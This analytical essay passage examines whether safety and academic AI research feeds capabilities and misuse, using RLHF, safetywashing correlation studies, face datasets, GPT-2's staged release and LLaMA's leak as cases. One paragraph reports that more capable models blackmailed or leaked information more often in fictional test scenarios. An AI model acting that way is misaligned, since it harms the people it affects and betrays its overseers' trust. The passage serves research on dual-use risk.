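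The other kind of evidence concerns timing. Christiano and colleagues cite much earlier work on learning from human ratings, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with modern neural networks. This suggests that somebody else would have developed the method. But Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. The critic added that by the time ChatGPT was released, Anthropic was the only other company that had set up its own RLHF system, and Anthropic consisted largely of people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

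Dated internal records from another laboratory would help most. The share would be small if Google had been planning the same thing in 2021 without relying on OpenAI's results, and much larger if it started only after reading about InstructGPT.

If others would have developed RLHF at about the same time, Christiano's team did little harm by developing it, but also little for safety. He replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That seems right, but it applies to the harm too. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought the safety benefits outweighed this.

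### Conjecture's objection to "others would do it"

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, made a broader attack. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) accepts that somebody might eventually have developed RLHF, but rejects this as a general excuse. It argues that few researchers work at the frontier, so good ideas can lie unused for years. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, was known to a small circle of hobbyists for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, laboratories began training models to do it. Conjecture adds that if every safety researcher used the same excuse, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

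The chain-of-thought example is good because it shows that an idea can be available long before it is widely used. The point about adding up is also sound, and resembles the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about judging each release of a model separately.

Conjecture's other argument, that a small step forward has large effects later because AI progress is exponential, is weaker. Suppose capabilities double every year and a new method makes them 2 per cent better, once. The absolute gap between capabilities with and without the method keeps growing, but every later level arrives only about ten days sooner. If the method instead makes growth 2 per cent faster permanently, a level due in ten years arrives about ten weeks early, and the time gained keeps growing.

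It therefore matters a lot whether RLHF gave AI a one-time advance or changed how fast the field moves. A better chatbot is mostly a one-time advance, but a race between Google and Microsoft could change the pace for years, which may be why the critic worried more about new competitors than about the method.

Conjecture and Christiano also disagree about what happens if researchers hold back. Christiano argues that without RLHF, people would underestimate what AI systems can do, and progress would come later but more abruptly. Conjecture replies that bringing out a model's hidden abilities means, in practice, discovering new capabilities. It wants overwhelming evidence before safety researchers do this, because anyone who finds an argument for going ahead already stands to gain money and prestige. This point about incentives is persuasive, but few projects could provide overwhelming evidence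 about their distant effects, so requiring it would stop a lot of useful safety work.

### Scaling inside a safety team

RLHF may have affected capabilities more by giving researchers a reason to build larger models than by improving the product. In a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, its founders recalled why they began to build larger language models at OpenAI. One said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models were not clever enough for it to work. Another said that the scaling work was done within the safety team that Dario Amodei had started. They thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take them, and safety, seriously.

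The forecasts turned out to be very useful to developers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* explains that several of the company's future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, which show that AI systems improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Partly because of these results, the team led the effort to train GPT-3. Investors can use the same graph that warns people how fast AI is improving to estimate what another billion dollars will buy.

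The founders did not invent the safety explanation afterwards. In 2019, Amodei had already told a journalist that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it and give it feedback. Safety was probably one motive among several, and people who now run a large AI company have an interest in remembering their early work as safety research. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei described a group at OpenAI who strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale alone would not be enough.

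In his exchange with the critic, Christiano said that the strongest criticism of safety researchers' influence concerned their role in training language models, and that RLHF mattered less. This seems plausible, since feedback training took less than 2 per cent of the computation that GPT-3 needed. He also pointed out that neither the Transformer nor the first GPT model had anything to do with alignment, so others had already done much of the early work. But the 2020 survey of AGI projects classed OpenAI as "active" on safety, and work that counts as safety activity can include work on scaling.

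### Measuring the overlap

The history of one method cannot show whether safety research usually speeds up capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took a more systematic approach, collecting the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general abilities such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capabilities score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on tests that researchers use to measure safety. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

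The correlations were 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, two popular tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences. For comparison, general capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By this measure, the kind of alignment that RLHF trains for was barely distinguishable from capability. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a bigger model and advertise its better scores as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing".

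The study found that capable models scored well on alignment tests, but this doesn't show that alignment research made them capable. Companies that can afford large models can also afford a lot of human feedback, and people prefer the answers of a more capable model regardless. The results are also limited to the models and tests of 2024.

A follow-up on newer models, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found a less consistent pattern. The researchers ran up to 22 models on four tests of agent safety. In one test, R-Judge, the model classifies records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. When the researchers gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records, scores correlated with general knowledge at 0.71. When they counted only how often a model correctly classified safe records, the correlation was 0.16. It had been 0.85 with only the first nine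 models.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of -0.44. So some safety properties don't automatically improve as models become more capable, and there is a stronger case for treating research on those properties as distinct from capabilities research.

*Safetywashing* has nevertheless inspired a proposal, in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), for a fund that would support only projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a set limit. Measuring that correlation requires a range of models and a suitable test. In 2017 RLHF had been tried on simulated robots and Atari games, so there were no language-model scores to correlate. The correlation could have been measured only once the method was already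 in use. A funder should also be careful about approving a grant based on a correlation if one more batch of models can move it from 0.85 to 0.16.

Christiano also argued more generally that safety research is a small part of the field and doesn't try to increase capabilities, so its accidental contribution to them must be small. Safety research has become a larger part of the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of accepted papers at the venues it examined, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Even so, if we assume that each safety paper did a tenth as much for capabilities as an ordinary paper, together they would add less than 1 per cent to progress.

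A few methods could be very influential despite that average, and RLHF is a good candidate. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which include RLHF. They do not say how much of the improvement is due to RLHF, and some of the other techniques have no safety purpose.

The overlap between safety and product methods may also grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control. If so, solving these problems also removes an obstacle to building and selling stronger systems. That would still be worthwhile if the alternative were stronger systems that nobody controls, but it would not slow development.

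### What a safety purpose tells an observer

Misuse is another possible side effect. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling an AI system more finely can also help people who want to misuse it, and asks alignment researchers to include a short assessment of this risk in their papers. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship. Neither paper recommends giving up alignment research. *Position* notes that models without safeguards already help criminals, and that failures will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests that work on robustness, which makes systems behave reliably in unusual conditions, may carry less risk of misuse.

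The safety purpose of RLHF did give observers some evidence of how the researchers would behave. They looked for failures and published them, including the endless rallies in Pong and the toxic text that InstructGPT produced on request. A team that cared only about sales might not have run those tests. The purpose also made the researchers likely to continue to the harder problems, as Christiano did.

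Observers could learn much less from it about what other people would do with the method, because safety researchers and companies both valued RLHF as a way to get systems that do what people ask. An assessor would do better to ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would pay for the result. For RLHF the answer was yes, which was fairly easy to guess from the 2017 paper's remarks about practical applications. The answer is less obvious for a test that detects when a model is lying, or a proof that a training method will fail. The question is also worth asking about newer safety projects such as LawZero's Scientist AI, a planned predictor that takes no actions.

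A yes is no reason to reject a project, since a safety method that nobody wants to use won't make many systems safer. But the assessor should then expect companies to adopt the method quickly, and should ask for a specific account of the safety benefit. Christiano, who does not think that progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment, also wants researchers to explain which important failure their work would help to fix.

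## Face-image datasets released for academic research

The Transformer and RLHF are well known because people found so many uses for them, which makes them poor evidence of how often research outputs are used beyond their stated scope. The uses of face datasets are easier to count, at least roughly, because researchers usually name the datasets they use in their papers.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied three datasets in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. From a list of 54 image datasets for recognising faces or people, they chose Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) because it was the most cited. They added DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the two most cited datasets that had been withdrawn by their creators.

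Many researchers use a derivative of a dataset instead of the original, such as a cropped or relabelled copy, or a model that someone else trained on the images. Peng and colleagues therefore collected papers that cited either an original dataset or one of its popular derivatives. By December 2020 there were 1,393 such papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for LFW. They sampled about a fifth of the papers for each of the first two datasets and 400 for LFW, spread across the years, for a total of 946 different papers. Peng then recorded whether each paper used the data, and in which version. In 42 of 446 cases he couldn't tell.

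The counts are minimums. The search missed some derivatives, and it covered only published research, so it left out any company that used the images without writing about it.

### What the creators said the images were for

| Dataset | Released | Stated purpose | Terms of use | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 2007 | Testing software that decides whether two photographs show the same person | None at release | No |
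| DukeMTMC | 2016 | Testing systems that follow several people across several cameras | Non-commercial; altered versions must carry the same licence | April 2019 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | Face recognition, using pictures of celebrities | Non-commercial research; no redistribution | April 2019 |

The published papers show that two of these purposes were broader than "academic research" suggests. The DukeMTMC paper presented performance measures designed for uses such as "sports, security, or surveillance". The MS-Celeb-1M paper, by Microsoft researchers, said that recognising celebrities could be applied directly to many real situations.

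LFW is the better example of a modest aim. Its creators named no application beyond the study of face recognition, and in 2007 the software did so badly on ordinary photographs that nobody could have sold a product by citing its LFW score. As the software improved, companies began to advertise their scores. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems advertised this way, one with a claimed accuracy of 99.88 per cent.

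In 2019, the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) added a disclaimer that nobody should use it to conclude that software is fit for commercial use, noting that the images were not diverse enough. When they released the dataset in 2007, they had presented its diversity as a strength, since older datasets mostly contained photographs taken in laboratories. The images were the same, but people were now relying on them for something much more serious. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes standard documentation for datasets, includes a sample datasheet for LFW that also advises against high-stakes uses.

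### DukeMTMC before and after its withdrawal

DukeMTMC contains images from video footage of people on Duke University's campus, who had not consented to being in a dataset. Other researchers then cropped the footage into pictures of individuals and released them as DukeMTMC-ReID, a dataset for testing person re-identification (recognising the same person in images from different cameras). The cropping relied on labels the original team had already supplied, and as far as Peng and colleagues could tell, a computer could do all of it. A new dataset for a task closely tied to surveillance therefore took almost no work to make, and it became much more popular than the original.

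Two investigators, Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, later drew attention to the lack of consent and reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data in research papers. The creators took the dataset down in April 2019. In June, one of them apologised in the student newspaper and explained that the team had broken the university ethics board's guidelines by filming outdoors instead of indoors and by making the data available without protections. The dataset's website had disappeared, so people who looked there found neither the explanation nor a request to stop using the data.

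Taking down the original DukeMTMC dataset did not end its use, because most researchers were using a derivative that was still available. Peng and colleagues found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in their sample of papers from 2020, which implies roughly 370 in the full collection. Only one of the 73 used the original dataset, while 63 used the derivative DukeMTMC-ReID.

Some of these papers were probably in progress or under review before April 2019. Most were also academic research, which the licence had always allowed. The 73 uses are good evidence that withdrawal works badly, but they don't measure how often the data was used outside its stated scope.

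The derivatives themselves give a better measure of how often later work went beyond a dataset's original scope. Peng and colleagues examined 41 and judged that 21 made possible a new application that raised ethical questions. One, for example, added masks to the faces in LFW so that researchers could work on recognising people who cover their faces. Seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". The figure of 21 slightly overstates departures from scope, because it includes DukeMTMC-ReID, and the original team had mentioned surveillance themselves.

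The ethics board could not have weighed most of this. Under American regulations, such boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they assess a study's risks. Yet the board's guidelines, written to protect the people being filmed, would also have limited later use if the team had followed them. People would have had to apply for the footage, which would have made it harder to crop and repost.

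### Models trained on MS-Celeb-1M

MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million images, and many of the "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people. When Microsoft removed it, it told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over" and gave no ethical reason. Copies remained on two public download sites. In the 2020 sample, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses: 11 of the original dataset, 17 of derivative datasets, and 26 of models that other people had trained on the images.

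Nearly half of these researchers therefore did not need the photographs. A pretrained face model has already learned which features distinguish faces, and deleting the photographs does not undo that.

Licence terms also weakened as the data moved away from its source:

| What people released | How many kept the non-commercial condition |
|---|---|
| Datasets derived from DukeMTMC | 4 of 4 |
| Datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M | 4 of 7 |
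| Collections of code and models trained on MS-Celeb-1M | 3 of 21 |

Of the other 18 collections, nine had licences that permit commercial use and nine had no licence. DukeMTMC probably did better because its licence explicitly required altered versions of the data to carry the same terms. Microsoft had forbidden redistribution, and its licence disappeared with the website.

It is unclear whether a licence condition on photographs also applies to a model trained on them. Peng and colleagues found 14 online posts that asked about this, which they describe as anecdotal evidence. One reply said that practically everyone assumes the condition doesn't apply, because the alternative would be extremely inconvenient. A company that trained a commercial model on the photographs would be breaking the licence fairly clearly, but one that downloaded the finished model would get the same benefit with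 much less legal risk. Dataset creators can close part of this loophole by saying in the licence what people may do with trained models. Meta later applied research-only terms directly to a model, its language model LLaMA.

Creators can also withdraw data more clearly. TinyImages contained offensive labels, and its creators asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Peng and colleagues prefer this approach, though they did not measure whether anyone complied.

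### From computer-vision papers to patents

Research papers are a poor guide to what companies and governments build. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) explain that tracing a method to a finished military or surveillance product is often impossible without leaked documents. Researchers have to use public records instead, such as contracts and patents.

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined computer-vision papers and the patents that cited them. According to the publisher's summary, in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they collected more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers. They looked for work on parts of the body, such as faces, on people's everyday activities, and on the places people occupy,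 such as homes, streets and offices. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

The researchers also noticed that papers often call people "objects", so a search for work on humans could miss much of it. In a statement from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane said they had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the common belief that only a small part of the field is harmful.

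The 90 per cent figure is strong evidence that the field is largely about people. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the category is wide enough to include software that extracts data about humans to stop a car from hitting pedestrians. But The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025) notes that most of the documents concerned human bodies and body parts, so the category's breadth does not fully explain the figure. The fivefold rise is harder to interpret. Computer-vision conferences grew from small seminars in the 1980s to events with thousands of participants, so the number of papers behind almost any kind of patent would have risen.

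A patent shows that somebody thought an invention was worth protecting, but not that anyone built it, sold it or used it on a crowd. A citation in a patent also doesn't prove that the inventor needed the cited paper. Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2025), in *Linking Science and Industry*, point out that both inventors and patent examiners add citations, and that many citations are only general background.

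A count of the papers cited in patents can include many irrelevant papers and miss some of the most useful ones. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, by Arts and Melluso, cites surveys in which inventors said that roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the papers cited in their patents had not been important to the invention. But among patents whose inventors said they had relied on science, 30 to 65 per cent cited no papers. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the published literature leaves out classified work and unpublished work in industry, which outsiders cannot count.

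Garcia and Katirai examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44 per cent. About 30 per cent of those with ties did not disclose them publicly. The study cannot trace any result to a product, because a sponsor may never use anything presented at the conference. But it shows that many organisations able to use the research for military or surveillance purposes are following it closely.

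### How often and how soon papers reach patents

Across science in general, the share of research that feeds into patents depends heavily on whether one counts indirect citations. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones reported that 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent through a chain of citations between papers. Direct citations are much rarer. *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) reported that, by early 2023, patents had cited about 5 to 6 per cent of papers published in 2011 in engineering and technology, and just over 8 per cent of the openly available ones in the life sciences.

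Patent applications are more likely to cite work from a whole project than an individual paper. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports that patent applications had cited work from 40 per cent of 6,671 projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. This is compatible with the lower rate for individual papers. If each paper has a 6 per cent chance of a patent citation, and the chances are independent, a project with eight papers has a 39 per cent chance that at least one will be cited.

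Estimates of the delay also differ. The European average was 3.7 years, though for some papers the delay was 10 or 12. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) puts the average at more than eight years for papers on responsible AI, which deals with matters such as fairness and transparency. Arts and Melluso worked back from American patents and found that the cited papers were 10 years old on average when the inventors applied. Part of the difference probably comes from the length of observation, because a count made soon after a project ends can include only early citations.

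An assessor who checks for later use three years after publication will therefore miss much of it, at least in patents. Public code repositories are a better early sign, because papers on responsible AI reached them much sooner than patents.

### Applying these rates to a project

Rates like these help estimate the probability of later use in the formula for added expected harm, and they are most helpful to someone who has to make a rule for many projects. A funder that supports dozens of face datasets can expect other researchers to build on the popular ones, and can expect withdrawal to fail once copies are in circulation. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* mentions at least 20 datasets that incorporate LFW. The funder can require all its datasets to start with access by application, which Peng and colleagues recommend for riskier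 data, and relax the rule where it proves unnecessary. It doesn't need to know in advance which datasets will spread.

The same rates are much less useful for judging one dataset. Peng and colleagues chose popular datasets from their list of 54, and the less popular ones may have had few derivatives or none, so an average across all 54 would not describe either group well.

It is also unclear which rate to apply. A project to develop software that spots diseased leaves in photographs, for example, belongs both to engineering, where patents directly cite about one paper in twenty, and to computer vision, where nine papers in ten extract data about people. The second figure is irrelevant to the project's own images, since the assessor already knows that they show leaves. It may still matter for the method, if the software is a new way to find any small object in a cluttered picture. The assessor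 has to read the proposal to find out whether it is.

Even a perfect estimate of how often people reuse a dataset would not measure how bad the consequences are or how much they depend on that dataset. One paper that Peng and colleagues quote tested its re-identification system on four large benchmarks, including DukeMTMC. Without DukeMTMC, the researchers could still have used the other three, so the dataset may have contributed little to better surveillance software. But nearly all of the privacy loss for the people filmed at Duke depended on this one project, because nobody else was about to release that footage.

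## GPT-2 and LLaMA, two language models with restricted release

The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M withdrew their data after other people had copied it. OpenAI and Meta tried to keep control of two language models from the start. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, but two students published their own version of the largest model before OpenAI did. In 2023, Meta offered LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but the model leaked within two weeks.

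### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a Transformer trained only to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It expected people to misuse such models for misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. It also expected the models to lead to writing assistants and better translation. The full model usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

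OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the risks. In May it decided to release larger versions in stages.

| Release in 2019 | Weights | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Expected misuse, but no evidence yet from real use |
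| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 between releases. In Cornell's study, readers gave news stories by the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. Stories by the next version scored 6.72, and those by the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that further training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce consistent propaganda.

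OpenAI also built a detector that could tell the full model's text from human writing about 95 per cent of the time. If a website received 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, and the detector was wrong about 5 per cent of each kind, it would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts would be written by people. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

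*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. Staff divided potential attackers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups such as those backed by governments. They then watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing the model but no working tools, and the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. Interest had declined by mid-May, probably because media coverage had died down.

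This is reasonable evidence about amateurs and small-time spammers, but very weak evidence about governments. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments rarely plan on public forums, and they knew that several had experimented with GPT-2. For most of the nine months, the public also had only the smaller versions, so the lack of misuse could not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released every version in February.

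### Two students at Brown University

When OpenAI released the third version in August, nobody had yet published a full-size model, although several organisations could train one. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded Conjecture, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published theirs. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers in Washington State had built to study fake news. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students argued that a great many others could do the same, and that large models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text.

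Because OpenAI had not released its training data, the students had to collect their own, which they called OpenWebText. The dataset became more influential than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023. Facebook used the data to develop the language model RoBERTa, and OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector on that model. OpenAI's defence against misuse therefore relied partly on data that the students had gathered to get around its restrictions.

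The cost of replication kept falling. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

### Assessing GPT-2 or the research behind it

OpenAI's evidence was mostly about particular versions of GPT-2: how convincing each one was, how easily a detector could recognise its text, and whether anyone had misused it. But OpenAI's February announcement also raised concerns about large language models in general. OpenAI predicted that these models would become easier to steer, and said that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole.

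Withholding the weights did not address these wider concerns, because OpenAI's paper made the main finding public on the first day. Training a model to guess the next word was enough to make it versatile, and OpenAI expected more data and computing power to improve it further. A well-funded laboratory could make more use of that finding than of the weights. By August, Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion weights. In 2020, OpenAI applied the finding in GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

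Some of the harms on the 2019 list did occur, but with later models. In 2024 OpenAI began publishing reports on influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT and its other products. Someone who assessed only GPT-2 in 2019 could have correctly judged it fairly harmless and still have learned little about what it would lead to.

### Who gains from publication

Prompted by the dispute over GPT-2, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to stop them. The paper leaves out the wider benefits of science, so its answer is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

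The first factor is "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. A paper is of little use to attackers who don't understand it or can't afford the computers needed to apply it. Some defensive research also helps attackers, since someone with a copy of a published detector can keep changing a text until the detector no longer flags it.

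Defenders gain little from being told about a danger they already know about or could easily have discovered. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be spread. When researchers find a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. But no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice, which criminals exploited in one case by using AI to imitate a chief executive on the telephone.

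Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, had criticised OpenAI's long delay by comparing it with the month or so that researchers usually wait before revealing a software flaw. The comparison is weak if there is no fix to wait for. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

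They expected publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A simple calculation shows why. Multiply the chance that someone can apply the research by the chance that they would not otherwise have it. The numbers here are invented:

| Potential attacker | Can apply it | Would not otherwise have it | Gain from publication |
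|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Small criminal group | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Large intelligence agency | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Who benefits from a release depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, while code helps people with less skill. Weights help people who could run a model but couldn't afford to train it. For GPT-2, that might have been a spammer with some programming ability but without $50,000 for training. Solaiman and colleagues similarly expected the staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills.

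### Judging a line of research

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much research an assessor should judge at once. The whole field of AI is too broad, because a lie detector and a robotic soldier carry different risks. But a single paper is too narrow, because its method may become dangerous only after someone improves it or applies it to a new problem. For instance, research on generating images later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

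Shevlane and Dafoe's other example is GPT-2. Critics of its staged release had objected that the model's text was too hard to direct to be of much use for automated disinformation. Grover and a model from Salesforce soon reduced that weakness by letting users specify details such as a title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing a paper by the family of models and methods that will follow it. A flaw in the first model is poor evidence of safety if other researchers are already trying to fix it.

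This is the best answer to the argument from limited aims, but it is difficult to apply because a family has no obvious boundary. An assessor who counted every descendant of the Transformer would again be judging nearly all of AI. One practical approach is to start with the improvements that the developers and their critics say are missing. GPT-2's developers pointed to more data and computing power, and its critics to better control. Researchers made substantial progress on both within about 15 months, so an assessor in 2019 could have foreseen these improvements fairly easily.

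Some researchers still rely on their choice of task to prevent misuse. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology. Only 48 completed it, so the percentages are rough. Although 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, about 32 per cent took no steps to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, at 23 per cent, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. One respondent preferred "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". Machine translation might have seemed such a task in 2017, but the transformer, developed that year mainly for translation, became the basis of GPT-2 and LLaMA.

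The respondents also thought about misuse more while planning and writing than after publication. That is unfortunate, because it is often easier to see how someone could misuse a model or dataset once it exists.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude one common defence of publication, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They would prefer researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

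Suppose five laboratories have independently found the same dangerous method. Each can truthfully say that its paper will make little difference, because any of the other four may publish. If all five reason this way, the method becomes public even though together they could have kept it private. Shevlane and Dafoe do take into account the chance that attackers will discover the method themselves, since researchers cannot prevent that by agreeing not to publish.

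Calculating the counterfactual share means taking other researchers' plans as fixed, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe ask what everyone should do. A conference or funder can set a rule for many researchers, so it should ask their question. A laboratory acting alone also has to consider what is already public. By November 2019 the students' model had been online for more than two months, so OpenAI would have protected hardly anyone by continuing to withhold its own.

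A forecast that somebody will publish deserves much less weight than evidence that somebody has already done so. Leahy, for example, announced a replica and then kept it private. OpenAI also struggled to learn how far other groups had got, which makes such forecasts easy to get wrong. Leahy's restraint achieved little, however, once the Brown students published their replica. A rule for the whole field works only if nearly everyone capable of publishing follows it.

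### LLaMA's licence and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the aim was to help researchers without large computers study language models and reduce problems such as bias and false statements. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta considered each application for access separately.

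LLaMA's purpose was modest, but the model was powerful. In *LLaMA*, Azhar, Touvron and colleagues (2023) reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Willison (2023) highlighted their remark that this version could run on a single graphics processor. Meta described LLaMA as suitable for many uses.

Fortune (2023) reported that LLaMA leaked to 4chan, an anonymous message board, within two weeks of its restricted release, and anyone could then download it. People shared it through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Meta asked GitHub to take down pages that linked to the files, but removing the links did not delete the copies people already had.

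Meta could not use the licence to get the weights back either, because it bound only the researchers Meta had approved. Meta could sue the leaker if it could identify that person, but people who downloaded the files from strangers had not agreed to the licence. It is also unclear whether copyright protects numbers that a computer has learned. Even a clear legal right would help only against people Meta could find and a court could reach. LLaMA runs without contacting Meta, so the company cannot see who is using it or switch it off.

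A leak can also ruin a staged release. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. It says that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or even years.

Other researchers quickly adapted LLaMA. In March 2023 a Stanford team released Alpaca, made by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. Another group of university researchers built Vicuna by training the 13-billion-parameter version on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Both projects were research, as the licence required, but they also showed everyone else how cheaply LLaMA could be turned into a chatbot.

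Meta dropped the research-only limit in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 to the public under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

### Military use in China

According to the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, November 2024), Chinese researchers built a military tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Two of the three institutions involved reportedly belonged to the army's leading research academy. The tool was meant to help gather intelligence and answer military questions, and its developers hoped to use it later for planning and training.

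Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) probably started with the research-only model. Reuters called it Llama 2 but gave the first LLaMA's release date, and the abstract of their Chinese paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, names LLaMA-13B. They trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogue records, and it scored higher than Vicuna on their tests of military questions.

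News reports made ChatBIT sound stronger than that. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put it at about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. The figure seems to come from the Vicuna developers' claim that their model had about 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper did not say whether anyone had put the model into service.

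Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorised and broke its rules, which prohibited military uses, and it dismissed the model as outdated. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, doubted that 100,000 records could achieve much, because most models learn from trillions of words and word pieces. But LLaMA had already learned from about a trillion of them, and its weights held what it had learned. The researchers only had to adapt it, and Stanford had adapted it into a useful chatbot with about half as many examples.

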